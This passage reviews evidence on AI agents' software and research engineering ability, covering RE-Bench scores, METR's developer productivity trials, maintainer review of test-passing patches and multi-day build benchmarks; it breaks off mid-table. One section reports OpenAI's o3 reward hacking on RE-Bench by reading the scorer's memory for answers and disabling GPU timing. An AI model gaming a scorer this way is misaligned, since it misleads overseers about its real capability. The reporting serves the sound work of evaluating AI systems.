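Google has continued to publish RE-Bench results as part of its safety tests. Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) averaged 1.04 on the 0-to-1 scale, and Gemini 3.1 Pro (February 2026) averaged 1.27 in its Deep Think mode, which uses more computation for reasoning. For Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind left out the two of the seven environments that need internet access.

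Gemini 3.1 Pro did especially well on Optimize LLM Foundry, where it cut the script's running time from 300 seconds to 47, half the time of the reference solution. Google DeepMind calls this double the human baseline. That is correct for speed, but the score on the logarithmic scale described above would be about 1.6. If Google used the same five environments as before, the other four must have averaged between 1.1 and 1.2, so this one task doesn't explain the whole average.

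An average of 1.27 means that the agent's best attempts usually beat the reference solutions. Whether they also beat the experts is less certain, because the best of four expert attempts can exceed 1 too, as in the example above. Google still uses the human results from 2024 for comparison. Agents that year scored only half as high as the experts at 32 hours, but most of that gap has probably closed. Claude Opus 4.6's strong results on the RE-Bench problems in METR's time-horizon suite also suggest that the gap has narrowed.

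Gemini 3 Pro scored about twice as high as the Gemini 2.5 models on the Scaling Law Experiment, but did about as well as they had on most of the other tasks. An agent can't improve its plan for a training run by trying many variants and checking the score, and Google doesn't count only the agent's best attempt. The improvement therefore has to come from better experiments or better reasoning about their results, unless the model had seen a solution in its training data, which is possible because the tasks are public.

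Newer Google models don't necessarily get a new RE-Bench score. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (July 2026) relies on the safety results for Gemini 3.1 Pro, on the grounds that the newer model has no meaningful new capabilities in the areas those tests cover. It also reports that Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 63.9% on MLE-Bench, another test of machine learning engineering, against 42.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini 3.1 Pro's RE-Bench score of 1.27 therefore likely understates what agents could score by the end of 2026.

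### Anthropic's training-code task

A similar test at Anthropic shows a much steeper rise. The company gives each new Claude model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up.

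Anthropic designed the task, ran it on its own models and chose to publish these figures. The earlier figure does match the system card for Claude Opus 4, which describes what appears to be the same task. The card gives an average speed-up of 2.993 times for Opus 4 and 1.875 for the smaller Claude Sonnet 4, against 4 for an expert's solution. The code runs on ordinary processors without a GPU. Both models beat the expert in their best runs, so even in 2025 a company that could make several attempts and keep the fastest would have matched the expert.

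Much of Claude's 52-fold speed-up depends on how wasteful the starting code was, so it doesn't make Claude 13 times as good as a researcher. Anthropic warns against expecting the same speed-up in real training runs. On a logarithmic scale like RE-Bench's, with the expert's fourfold speed-up as the reference, Opus 4 would score about 0.8 and Mythos Preview about 2.9. Anthropic's figures also include no human result beyond eight hours. A researcher who reached a fourfold speed-up in that time might reach tenfold or thirtyfold by the end of the week.

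Even so, in eleven months Claude went from falling short of a day's expert work on this task in 2025 to far exceeding it by the spring of 2026. The explanation that agents stop improving after the first few hours no longer fits tasks of this kind.

### What a score on demand can still show

All these tasks suit agents unusually well because the agent can check its progress at any time. It can try an idea, see within minutes whether the score improved, and discard the idea if it didn't. An agent that has ten bad ideas for every good one can still do excellent work if it can test them quickly. The engineer with the slow exports could use such an agent to speed up her file-writing code, but not to discover that the customers needed the file by eight o'clock, because no score measured that.

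A visible score also makes cheating easier. In METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), OpenAI's o3 cheated in about 30% of its runs on RE-Bench, compared with 0.7% on HCAST, the largest group of tasks in METR's suite. On one RE-Bench task, it eventually cheated in every run. METR suspects that o3 cheated more on RE-Bench because it could read the entire scoring program, although the tasks were also harder and the scaffold was different.

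In one kernel task, o3 cheated by writing a "kernel" that searched the scoring program's memory for the correct answer, which the program had already computed for comparison, and returned it. It also disabled the step that lets the scorer time the GPU, so the kernel appeared to take almost no time. Telling the model not to cheat barely reduced its cheating on Optimize LLM Foundry. METR knew of only one comparable case among human testers, who earned more for better scores.

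Best-of-k makes this problem worse because it keeps only the highest score. If one run in twenty contains successful cheating that nobody notices, a sample of 16 runs will include at least one such run 56% of the time (1 − 0.95¹⁶), and that run may well set the score. METR excludes the successful cheating it finds, but each of its two detection methods missed cases that the other caught. The reliability of a recent model's RE-Bench score therefore depends on how well the highest-scoring runs were inspected.

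RE-Bench remains useful mostly for the evidence that low scores provide. An agent that can't improve a training script when it can measure the script's speed is unlikely to run a research project without such a measure. Google uses the benchmark this way, as an early warning for the point at which AI could do all the work of one of its research teams. High scores are harder to interpret because they don't show whether the agent could have chosen the problem or recognized a good result by itself.

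Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4 gave an early example of how far results on kernel optimization and research projects can diverge. On a kernel task, the model's best speed-up was more than 70-fold, compared with about 16-fold for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On a set of small research projects modeled on the work of Anthropic's staff, it scored 0.355, below the older model's 0.440. Anthropic thought that prompts tuned for the older model might explain some of the drop.

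## The 2025 randomized trial of experienced developers and its follow-up

RE-Bench tasks come with instructions and a score, so someone new to them can start at once. Many programming jobs instead involve changing large, old programs that the developers have known for years. In early 2025, METR ran a trial that timed developers doing this kind of work with and without AI tools. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) found that the developers took 19% longer to finish a task when they could use AI, although they believed it had made them faster (*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*).

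### How the trial worked

The 16 participants contributed to open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. They were high-context workers, like the engineer with the slow exports. On average, they had worked on their project for five years and made 1,500 changes to it. The projects were on average about ten years old and had 1.1 million lines of code.

Each developer listed real jobs, such as bugs to fix or features to add, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. METR then decided at random, with equal odds, whether the developer could use AI on each job. Several earlier studies had measured output by counting lines of code or proposed changes. AI can raise both counts without more work getting done, for example if people write longer code or split one change into three. In METR's trial, the developers defined each job before they knew whether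 they could use AI on it.

On tasks where AI was allowed, developers could use any AI tools they liked, or none. Most used Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in AI chat and agent, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The developers recorded their screens and reported how long they had actively worked on each task, including any revisions after another contributor's review. METR paid them $150 an hour.

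The developers completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI and 110 without. Tasks took two hours on average because METR had asked the developers to break longer jobs into pieces of two hours or less where they could. The trial therefore covers tasks that take hours, not multi-day projects. The engineer with the exports would have had to divide her work from Tuesday to Thursday into about a dozen tasks, and most of her work on Monday would have come before the first task.

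### Estimating the time ratio

Nobody did the same task twice, so METR couldn't compare the two times for any single task. It compared the two groups of tasks, using the developers' forecasts to adjust for difficulty, with this formula:

log T = α + β·AI + δ·log F + ε

T is the time the task took, and F is the developer's forecast of the time without AI. The variable AI is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 otherwise, and ε covers everything else that affected the time. METR fitted α, β and δ to the data. Differences between logarithms correspond to ratios between times, so for tasks with the same forecast, e^β is the ratio of the time with AI to the time without it. METR's result corresponds to a β of about 0.174, and e^0.174 is 1.19.

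Adjusting for the developers' forecasts reduced the estimated slowdown from 34% to 19%. Random assignment happened to put slightly harder tasks in the AI group. Developers had forecast that these would take an average of 116 minutes without AI, compared with 106 minutes for the other group, so they should have taken about 9% longer anyway. Dividing 1.34 by 1.09 leaves a slowdown of a little over 20%. The regression, which gives less weight to a few very long tasks, puts it at 19%.

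The 95% confidence interval for the slowdown runs from 2% to 39%. On a task that takes two hours without AI, that is between 2 and 47 extra minutes, with a best estimate of 23. The trial is good evidence that AI did not save these developers time, but weaker evidence that the slowdown was as large as a fifth. Three quarters of the developers took longer with AI.

The trial timed developers working with a model, so it doesn't measure how well the model would have done alone. Suppose an agent could finish a two-hour task by itself in ten minutes, and a developer would need another twenty to check the result. A developer who watched and corrected every step might still spend more than two hours on it, and the trial would record a slowdown. Conversely, a tool could save a person half an hour on every task without being able to finish any of them alone.

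The models were also early. The developers did most of the tasks in February and March 2025, and even Claude 3.7 Sonnet is 21 months older than GPT-6.2 Astra.

### Why AI cost time

METR labelled 143 hours of screen recordings to see how the developers spent their time. On tasks with AI, they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting for the model and reviewing its output. Reviewing and cleaning up AI output took about 9% of their time, and waiting took about 4%. They were also idle slightly more often.

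Becker and colleagues examined 20 possible reasons for the slowdown and found evidence for five of them. Developers were too optimistic about AI, so they may have kept using it even when it slowed them down. They knew their projects so well that AI wasn't much help. The projects were large and complex, and the models lacked the developers' unwritten knowledge of them. The models were also unreliable, and developers accepted fewer than 44% of their suggestions. One developer spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI before he threw the changes away and solved it himself.

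The evidence for these causes comes from interviews and comparisons within small groups of tasks. For example, AI slowed developers down more on types of task in which they considered themselves experts. That fits the familiarity explanation, but METR calls the whole analysis speculative because the trial was too small to test the causes separately.

METR could rule out several less interesting explanations with more confidence. Developers who used similar editors with and without AI still took 24% longer with AI, so an unfamiliar editor wasn't the cause. Inaccurate reporting wasn't the cause either. On tasks with usable recordings, the slowdown was 25% when measured by recording length and 24% when measured by reported times. Developers broke the ban on AI in only three of the 54 recordings that METR checked. Some developers failed to finish tasks they had committed to, but the slowdown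 was 21% among those who finished all of theirs.

Lack of practice with AI tools is harder to dismiss as an explanation. Only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before. The developers' results did not visibly improve over their first 50 hours with it. The one developer with more than 50 hours was faster with AI, but one person is too few to show that practice was the reason.

Developers may also have done more work on the tasks with AI. They wrote 47% more code per hour of forecast time on those tasks, though a difference this large could be due to chance. If the extra code was useful, the time comparison makes AI look worse than it was. However, developers who said AI had led them to expand their tasks slowed down less than the others, when they should have slowed down more if extra work explained the slowdown.

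### One developer's 19 tasks

Domenic Denicola, one of the participants, wrote about his experience in the trial. He maintains jsdom, which reproduces much of a web browser in JavaScript, and he completed 19 tasks over about a month of weekends. The trial allowed him to use AI on nine of them. Finding out why some tests ran slowly took him 4 hours and 7 minutes, although he had forecast 30 minutes. Writing a large batch of tests took 4 hours and 20 minutes instead of the one hour he had forecast.

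The agents' tests didn't follow the conventions of the files next to them, so he had to keep checking the work and rewriting his prompt. Eventually he would get three or four good tests in a row before the agent went wrong in some bizarre way and he had to restart it. The agents also got stuck on simple jobs such as alphabetizing file names. On another task, a Gemini model kept adding a constant that isn't in the web standard, apparently because older parts of the standard have similar constants.

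Denicola warns against drawing strong conclusions from single tasks, since his forecasts were wrong in both directions with and without AI. He had little experience with coding agents before the trial, but he doubts that this explains much of the slowdown, because he found Cursor's agent easy to learn. He thinks the size of the project, his own expertise in it and the unreliability of the models are more likely causes. He expects a different way of working to save more time in future. During the trial he worked on one task at a time, so he could not make progress whenever the agent got stuck. If he did the nine tasks again, he would write detailed instructions for all of them and run nine agents at once. If one agent wasted half an hour, he would lose little time, because he would be reviewing another one's code.

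### Felt speed and measured speed

Before the trial, the developers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%. Afterwards, they estimated that AI had cut their time by 20%, but the trial measured a 19% increase. Economists and machine learning experts who read a description of the trial also predicted savings, of 39% and 38% respectively.

The developers had a good idea of which tasks would take long and some idea of where AI would help. AI did not slow them down on the tasks where they expected it to save at least a third of their time. But they were wrong about its overall effect, which is hard to notice from experience because a developer does each task only once, with or without AI, and has to imagine how long it would have taken the other way.

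Denicola recognizes the mistake in his own case. Getting an agent to write repetitive tests with as little help as possible felt like a game. He enjoyed it more than writing the tests himself, but he doesn't think it was faster. Without AI, he just sat down and coded. Some developers may have knowingly accepted slower work because using AI was more comfortable, and 69% kept using Cursor after the trial.

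This gap is a reason to distrust any estimate of AI's benefits based on asking its users. The problem has come up again at Anthropic, where METR examined internal data from August to October 2026. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), employees guessed in informal polls that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. METR considered this very weak evidence. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. The two figures measure different things, since a company doesn't speed up by as much as each of its employees, so employees' overestimates can't explain the whole difference.

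### The follow-up of August 2025

METR began a second trial in August 2025, as agents such as Claude Code and Codex were spreading among open-source developers. Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones contributed more than 800 tasks. The new group came from a wider range of projects, including smaller and newer ones. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (February 2026), Becker, Rush and colleagues reported the results and explained why they did not trust them.

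| Group | Developers | Change in task time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Follow-up, returning developers | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Follow-up, new developers | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity research*, objects to posts that present the follow-up as proof of an 18% productivity boost. That figure comes from ten people, its confidence interval includes a 9% slowdown, and METR regards the data as compromised.

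The main problem was that developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part because they would have had to do a randomly chosen half of their tasks without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made refusing easier. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part told METR that they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 hours without it.

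Leaving out a few such tasks can hide most of the benefit. Suppose a developer has nine tasks that each take 2 hours without AI and 1.8 hours with it, and a tenth that takes 20 hours without AI and 2 hours with it. Across all ten, AI cuts the total time by roughly half, from 38 hours to about 18. If he keeps the tenth task out of the trial, the saving on the other nine is only 10%.

Agents also made time harder to measure. Developers often worked on something unrelated while an agent ran, and some had trouble saying how long they had spent on the original task. Others were less likely to finish the tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them.

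METR thinks the true time savings were probably larger than the table shows. The missing people and tasks support that view, but some of the other problems could have made the measured savings too high. Some developers said the quality of their finished work differed between the two conditions, for example in how many tests they wrote. If they wrote fewer tests with AI, part of the measured savings came from doing less work.

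The results also don't fit well with METR's explanation of the first trial. If AI slowed developers down because their projects were large, old and familiar, it should have helped the new group more than the returning developers, because the new group included smaller and newer projects. Instead, the estimate for the new group is closer to zero. This may be chance, since the intervals overlap so much, and the ten developers who chose to come back may differ from the six who didn't.

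*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), a reanalysis by a pseudonymous blogger, estimates the speedup from AI at 6% across the whole sample, 12% on tasks where developers had expected AI to save a lot of time, and 25% for the developer with the highest estimate. The last figure is partly due to luck, because the highest estimate would be above average even if AI helped every developer equally.

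AI had probably stopped slowing these developers down by the end of 2025, and METR believes AI was speeding them up by early 2026, though the follow-up can't show by how much. METR is considering shorter and better-paid experiments, as well as trials in which METR chooses the tasks.

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers about how AI had changed the value of their work, which can differ greatly from its effect on speed. For example, a researcher might use AI to build an interactive display of her data in an hour instead of a week. She has worked about 40 times as fast, but the display isn't worth a week of her time, because she would never have spent that long on it. The median respondent reported producing 1.4 to 2 times as much value because of AI. METR doubts that the effect is this large, with good reason, since developers in the first trial thought AI had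 sped them up when it had slowed them down.

### Output inside one company

Researchers can also compare how much developers produce before and after they start using AI, which doesn't require anyone to give it up. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling engineers' productivity within a year. The company measured productivity by counting merged pull requests, which are proposed code changes that have been accepted into the codebase.

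Merged pull requests per engineer had roughly doubled by April 2026, the tenth month. To find out how much of this was due to AI, He and colleagues followed 802 developers from January 2024. They measured how each developer's monthly output changed after the developer first used AI, relative to the change among colleagues whose AI use had stayed the same. If a developer went from 10 pull requests a month to 13 while those colleagues went from 10 to 11, the estimated effect of AI would be an increase of about 18%.

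Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and kept growing until it had doubled after about nine months of use. In a stricter analysis, which compares developers within the same calendar month, the total gain was about 50%. The growth may come from practice or from better models, since Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 both came out during the study and the company's records don't show which model each developer used.

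He and colleagues found that the additional pull requests were larger than before and included a higher share of new features and bug fixes, the opposite of what we would expect if engineers had split their work into smaller pull requests because they knew the company was counting them. Additional working days explained at most a fifth of the increase. The effect is less certain than in a randomized trial because developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use, and some may have used more because they had a busy month ahead. The company paid for unlimited AI use, so its gains are probably near the top of what other companies could expect.

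The gains were concentrated in code repositories created since 2022 and barely visible in older ones. This supports METR's view that old projects are harder for AI to help with, and extends the evidence to early-2026 models.

By the end of the study, the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored. If the agents had needed no help with that work, the company should have been able to far more than double its number of pull requests, although a shortage of worthwhile tasks could also have limited the increase. People still had to review the code, and each reviewer's load doubled. Reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment, but the share of changes that the company later had to undo did not rise.

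### From written code to finished software

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed the effects of AI further, to the point where software reaches its users. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. To estimate what each developer would have done without AI, they used a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier.

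Developers who had adopted every kind of AI tool in the study, including agents that work unsupervised, made 180% more commits (recorded changes to code), but worked on only 50% more projects and put out only 30% more releases (numbered versions that users install). The gap between growth in code and growth in releases was even wider for agents that work alongside a developer, which increased lines of code by 741% and releases by 20%.

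Demirer and colleagues explain this with a model in which AI output and human effort are poor substitutes. If a team writes ten times as much code but has no more time to review, combine and test it, it can't release ten times as much software. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, where zero would mean that AI output can't replace human effort at all. With equal weights for code C and human effort H, both set to 1 at the start, this gives

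output = (½·C⁻³ + ½·H⁻³)^(−1/3)

Doubling C while H stays at 1 raises output by 21%. Multiplying C by ten raises it by 26%, and any further increase adds at most a fraction of a percent. The equal weights are illustrative, and the full model has several such stages in a row, each of which limits the gain in the same way.

Most of the app marketplaces in the study had more new apps from mid-2025 on, but total use of new apps did not increase. The additional apps may have been poor, or users may not have found them yet. The study leaves out software that companies write for their own use, such as the billing company's export job.

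In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) found a similar limit in records from 718 firms, where AI increased coding more than it increased finished software. TechRadar's *AI agents are great at writing new code* reports that developers produced 30% more code and 23% more pull requests, with no statistically significant increase in completed software. The average time to review and merge a pull request rose from about 7 days to 10.5. After firms adopted agents, reviewers also wrote more comments and sent a larger share of changes back for revision.

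## Code that passes its tests but would not be merged

Reviewers often send back code that works, as the engineer's colleague did with her export job on Thursday.

A test suite runs the code on chosen inputs and compares the results with the expected ones. For example, a test might export an account with three bills and check that the file has three rows and the right total. If every test passes, the code works for the cases tested. Maintainers, who are responsible for a project's code, also have to think about the people who will change it later. They want documentation, new tests that will fail if a later change breaks the feature, and code that follows the project's usual style and reuses its existing functions. They also check that the change does everything requested, including the parts that no test covers.

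Most benchmarks rely on tests because they are easy to rerun on each new model. METR calls this algorithmic scoring, as opposed to holistic scoring, in which a person judges the whole change.

### Eighteen issues and no mergeable code

METR's *Research Update* (August 2025) scores the same agent's work both ways. METR took 18 issues (requests for a fix or a feature) from two open-source projects in its randomized trial, whose developers worked to standards like these. The developers had needed 1.3 hours per issue on average. METR gave the issues to an agent that used Claude 3.7 Sonnet in a simple scaffold, then ran the tests from the developers' solutions on the agent's work. The agent could not see the tests.

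The agent passed all the tests in 38% (±19 points) of its runs. METR then picked one run per issue at random and reviewed 15 of them by hand. Four of the 15 had passed the tests, and none was ready to merge.

| Problem | Runs that failed the tests (11) | Runs that passed (4) |
|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation missing or below standard | 89% | 75% |
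| Formatting, style or type errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other quality problems, such as wordy or brittle code | 64% | 50% |

Every run had at least three of the five problems. Apart from errors in the core function, the problems were about as common in runs that passed the tests as in runs that failed, though only four runs passed, which is a very small sample.

One issue was a request for a function that cuts text between visible characters. A computer may store a single emoji as several characters, so an ordinary cut can split it. The agent's function worked and passed the tests. But the agent wrote its own code to count visible characters, although the project already had a function for that, and added unnecessary type checks. The documentation and tests were also inadequate. METR estimated that a person would need 15 minutes to fix these problems.

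METR estimated that repairing the agent's code would take an average of 42 minutes per run, or 26 minutes for runs that had passed the tests. Since the developers took 78 minutes to do an issue from scratch, the agent's draft should have saved them about half an hour. The trial found no such saving with models of the same period. One reason may be that the repair time doesn't include writing the prompt, waiting for the agent or reading its code. METR's staff also based the estimates on comparing the agent's code with the human solution, and they describe the estimates as very rough.

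Both projects are large and have unusually strict standards, so the agent might have done better on other projects. The choice of model may also have mattered. In a forum discussion of the results, *METR Research Update*, one commenter called Claude 3.7 Sonnet perhaps the most notorious model for ignoring what users want, and hoped to see the experiment repeated with a newer model.

### Maintainers review patches that passed SWE-bench

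METR's next study, *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), covered more models and had actual maintainers review the code. It draws on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that runs tests to score patches (proposed code changes) for 500 issues from 12 open-source projects. Four maintainers from three of these projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches for 95 of the issues. The patches came from five models, the newest being GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

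Maintainers sometimes reject good work, so METR also gave them 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged. It did not tell them which patches came from AI. The maintainers accepted 68% of the human patches. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model whose patches the maintainers accepted for 34% of the issues would score 50%.

After this correction, the models scored on average 24 percentage points lower when maintainers judged their patches than when tests did, compared with 35 points lower without it. These gaps imply that the average model passed the tests on about 58% of issues and that maintainers accepted its patches on about 23%, or 33% after the correction. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass the tests.

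The correction is uncertain because it depends on only 47 human patches. Their true acceptance rate could be anywhere from about 55% to 81%, which would put the gap between 16 and 30 points. The gap would still be large, but "half" is only approximate.

METR removed debugging files the agents had left behind and asked the maintainers to ignore missing tests, which favored the agents. The study may also have disadvantaged the agents, because maintainers who recognized a human patch as one their project had already merged may have been more likely to accept it.

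Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* points out that developers write the tests in a pull request to check one specific change, so they may reject other valid solutions. METR assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests. When it had maintainers review a small sample of such patches, they found valid patches for only one of 27 issues, so the assumption probably made little difference.

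Some of the rejected patches had serious faults: they passed the tests but didn't solve the problem, or they broke other code. Others had only quality problems, and these accounted for more of the difference between models over time. Maintainers accepted only a few more patches from Claude Opus 4 than from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many of Opus 4's failures were only in quality, where the older model had failed the tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mainly on quality. GPT-5 was much weaker on quality than Anthropic's models.

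METR also converted the results into time horizons. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes based on the tests and 8 minutes based on the maintainers' decisions. The same factor would reduce a horizon of one working week to about six and a half hours. This is only an illustration, because the factor comes from small fixes (the human patches changed 17 lines on average) and a model more than a year old. METR is confident that tests greatly overstate the horizon, but not in the exact figures.

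It's unclear from the study whether the gap is growing. The maintainers' scores rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test scores, but most of that difference disappears when METR includes only models that were the best of their time. A commenter in *Are LLMs not getting better?*, a forum discussion of the trend, objected that the data end just before Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, which many users considered a clear step up in quality.

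### Scores for models of late 2026

FrontierCode, a benchmark from Cognition, which sells a coding agent, covers newer models. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* describes 150 tasks that more than 20 open-source maintainers helped build. Each task took 40 hours of work. The maintainers wrote down what they would look for in a review. According to The Context's *FrontierCode* (2026), some of these criteria cover "blockers", such as wrong behavior, poor performance or changes outside the scope of the request. Others cover problems, such as poor style or readability, that lower the quality of a patch but wouldn't necessarily stop a merge. The current version also runs tests that the agent can't see, as Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* explains.

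LLM Reference's *FrontierCode Main* lists published scores on the 100 hardest tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 54.6, taken from Cognition's data in October 2026, followed by Claude Opus 5 with 53.4, from July, and GPT-6 Astra. The results suggest that the best models still often miss what maintainers ask for on hard issues, though the score combines test results with marks for quality and so isn't the percentage of patches that maintainers would merge. These scores can't be compared with METR's figures, which come from easier issues and from maintainers who read each patch.

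### The effect of messiness

Real work can also be harder to do because the goal is vague or the worker can't tell whether she is on the right track. METR calls such features messiness. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), a revised version of the paper that introduced time horizons, Kwa, West and colleagues measured how much messiness lowers agents' success.

Two contractors and a researcher checked each task from HCAST and RE-Bench for 16 features and gave it one point for each feature it had. The features included whether the task came from real life without simplification, whether an early mistake could do permanent damage, whether the worker had to find out things she could not have known in advance, and whether she lacked a ready-made way to check her answer. The average task scored 3.2 and none scored above 8, whereas writing a good research paper would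 score between 9 and 15.

The export job would score about 7 by these definitions. It is a real request, nobody has said how they will judge the result, and no program can check the work in progress or score the result. The engineer has to ask the customers what they need, because a faster export could satisfy the wording of the request and still be useless to them. Her duplicate rows came from the queue's settings, so she could not easily tell whether her own code was at fault.

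Kwa and colleagues compared each task's success rate with the rate expected from its length and found that each extra point of messiness lowered success by about 8 percentage points. If agents complete 60% of ordinary tasks of a certain length, they would complete only about 30% of equally long tasks that are as messy as the export job. This is a rough, linear estimate from models released up to early 2025. It may also overstate the effect of messiness, because the researchers chose features they already expected to cause agents trouble.

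Agents did worse on messier tasks, but their success rate did not rise more slowly there. Among tasks that take people less than an hour, it rose by 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025 for both the messier and the cleaner half. No task scored above 8 for messiness, so the result is weak evidence about research projects or the messiest engineering work.

Making a task messier for people doesn't always make it harder for an agent. Kwa and colleagues modified a task that involved finding a fact in a collection of reports. They gave the files meaningless names and no longer said which report held the answer. People took 53 minutes instead of 24, but the success rate of OpenAI's o1 rose from 34% to 50%. In the original version, o1 often searched for the phrase "AR report", found nothing because the report had a slightly different name, and guessed. Without the phrase, it searched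 more widely.

### Whether a round of review would fix it

In both of METR's comparisons, the agents submitted their work once and got no feedback, while human developers usually revise their code after review. METR says its results don't show that agents are unable to meet maintainers' standards, and thinks better instructions could probably solve many of the quality problems.

Missing instructions may explain some of the failures in METR's 2025 study, but not all of them. METR did not ask the agent for documentation, so one more sentence in the prompt might have prevented many of the documentation failures. But METR did tell the agent to run the project's style checks, and 11 of the 15 runs still had formatting, style or type errors.

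Many of the agents' rejected patches needed substantial work. In 2026, METR applied a more lenient standard, asking maintainers how close each patch was to being mergeable and counting it as a success if they put it at 80% or more. About 85% of the human patches met this standard, but the agents' scores were still only about half their test scores. Nobody gave the agents the maintainers' comments and a second try, which would have tested more directly how much work the patches needed.

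Agents' code fares better in GitHub pull requests because people can correct it. Help Net Security's *Small teams are the heaviest users of AI coding agents* (2026) covers a study by Maliha Noushin Raida and Daqing Hou of 25,264 such pull requests from May to July 2025. A single developer reviewed the agent's code and made any fixes in 79% of them, and about 81% of those pull requests were merged. In a larger sample, *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) found that projects merged 71% of agents' pull requests, but only 43% of those from GitHub's Copilot. Rejected pull requests tended to be larger and to fail more automatic checks.

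These rates don't contradict METR's. Many of the developers were probably reviewing work they had requested themselves, in projects with lower standards than scikit-learn's, and they could fix the code before merging it. Not every unmerged pull request is bad. *Why Are AI Agent Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* (2026), which covers 8,106 bug fixes, found that timing and the project's workflow also contributed to fixes going unmerged.

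Reviewers can also merge code that doesn't do what it should. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) looked at agents' attempts to make slow software faster. Projects merged 41% of these, compared with 80% of similar fixes by people. Of the 30 merged fixes the researchers measured, 18 delivered the intended improvement, while nine brought no significant gain or made things worse. In 17 of 28 cases, the tests that came with the fix also passed on the old, slow code, so they couldn't show that the fix had worked.

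Fixing a fault therefore takes little time only if the reviewer can find it quickly. They can see at a glance that documentation is missing, but they have to measure the software to find out that a change has made it no faster. On small jobs, even a quick review uses up much of the time saved. In an early test on METR's own code, Kwa and colleagues found that maintainers spent an average of 3.5 minutes judging each agent's attempt, and some of the issues would have taken the maintainers only five minutes to fix without an agent. An agent would have to succeed on more than 70% of five-minute issues to save any time.

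This extra review work falls most heavily on large open-source projects. In *Navigating Open Source Software Development in the Generative AI Era*, Carter (2026) reports on a Linux Foundation survey in which 64% of maintainers of large projects said that AI-assisted contributions had lengthened reviews. The contributions often look clean at first but lack proper tests or don't fit the project's design. Maintainers estimated that a quarter of all incoming pull requests were low-quality AI work. Much of this work comes from people who submit code they don't understand, so its poor quality reflects how they use the models as much as what the models can do.

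The burden on maintainers can also shrink. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the data-transfer tool curl, complained in 2025 that worthless AI-written reports of security holes were overwhelming his project. Help Net Security's *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (2026) reports that by April 2026 the worthless reports had stopped and he was getting more and more good ones, nearly all written with AI's help. A report is easier to get right than a patch because its author doesn't have to write code that fits the project.

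## Multi-day software builds: hard benchmarks and the port of Bun

The patches that maintainers reviewed for METR were small fixes. In 2026, several research groups gave agents whole programs to build, and most attempts failed. That year, two Anthropic employees also reported that teams of agents had built or translated very large programs in two weeks or less.

### SWE-Marathon: 20 projects of a week or more

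*SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu et al., 2026) tested agents on 20 projects, each of which its designers estimate would take an expert 40 to 400 hours. (The longest task in METR's January 2026 suite was 30 hours.) Eight projects reproduce existing software, for example by translating a 70,000-line Java program into Rust. Five copy well-known products such as Slack and Excel, five involve machine learning, and two are optimization problems.

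In the Slack task, the agent has to build a workplace chat program that runs as three servers. Messages in a channel must appear in the same order everywhere, even if people write to different servers at the same moment. When one server crashes, the other two must keep working. The program must also let people join from IRC, an older chat system, and have a web page that ordinary users can understand. The instructions specify these results, and the agent chooses the design.

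Most tasks include some tests that the agent can run while it works, but the score depends on stricter tests that it can't see. For the Slack task, the hidden tests include 129 checks of the program's functions, 11 of the IRC connection and three in which a server crashes. Another agent then opens the program in a browser and tries to sign up, find a channel and write a message. The score is the lower of the two results. One chat program passed all the server tests but failed the task because the browser agent couldn't get past the registration window.

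Desai and colleagues ran 13 combinations of model and scaffold five times on each task, for a total of 1,300 runs. The newest models included Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. No combination succeeded in more than 30% of its runs.

The average run used 27.2 million tokens, far more than any context window holds. The models wrote about 0.5% of these. The rest was mostly earlier text from the run, counted again each time the scaffold sent it back to the model. The median was lower, at 7.6 million, because a few very large runs raised the average.

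Desai and colleagues had GPT-5.5 read the records of failed runs on ten of the tasks to find out why the agents failed. It identified a cause in 526 of those runs.

| Main cause | Share of failures | Example |
|---|---|---|
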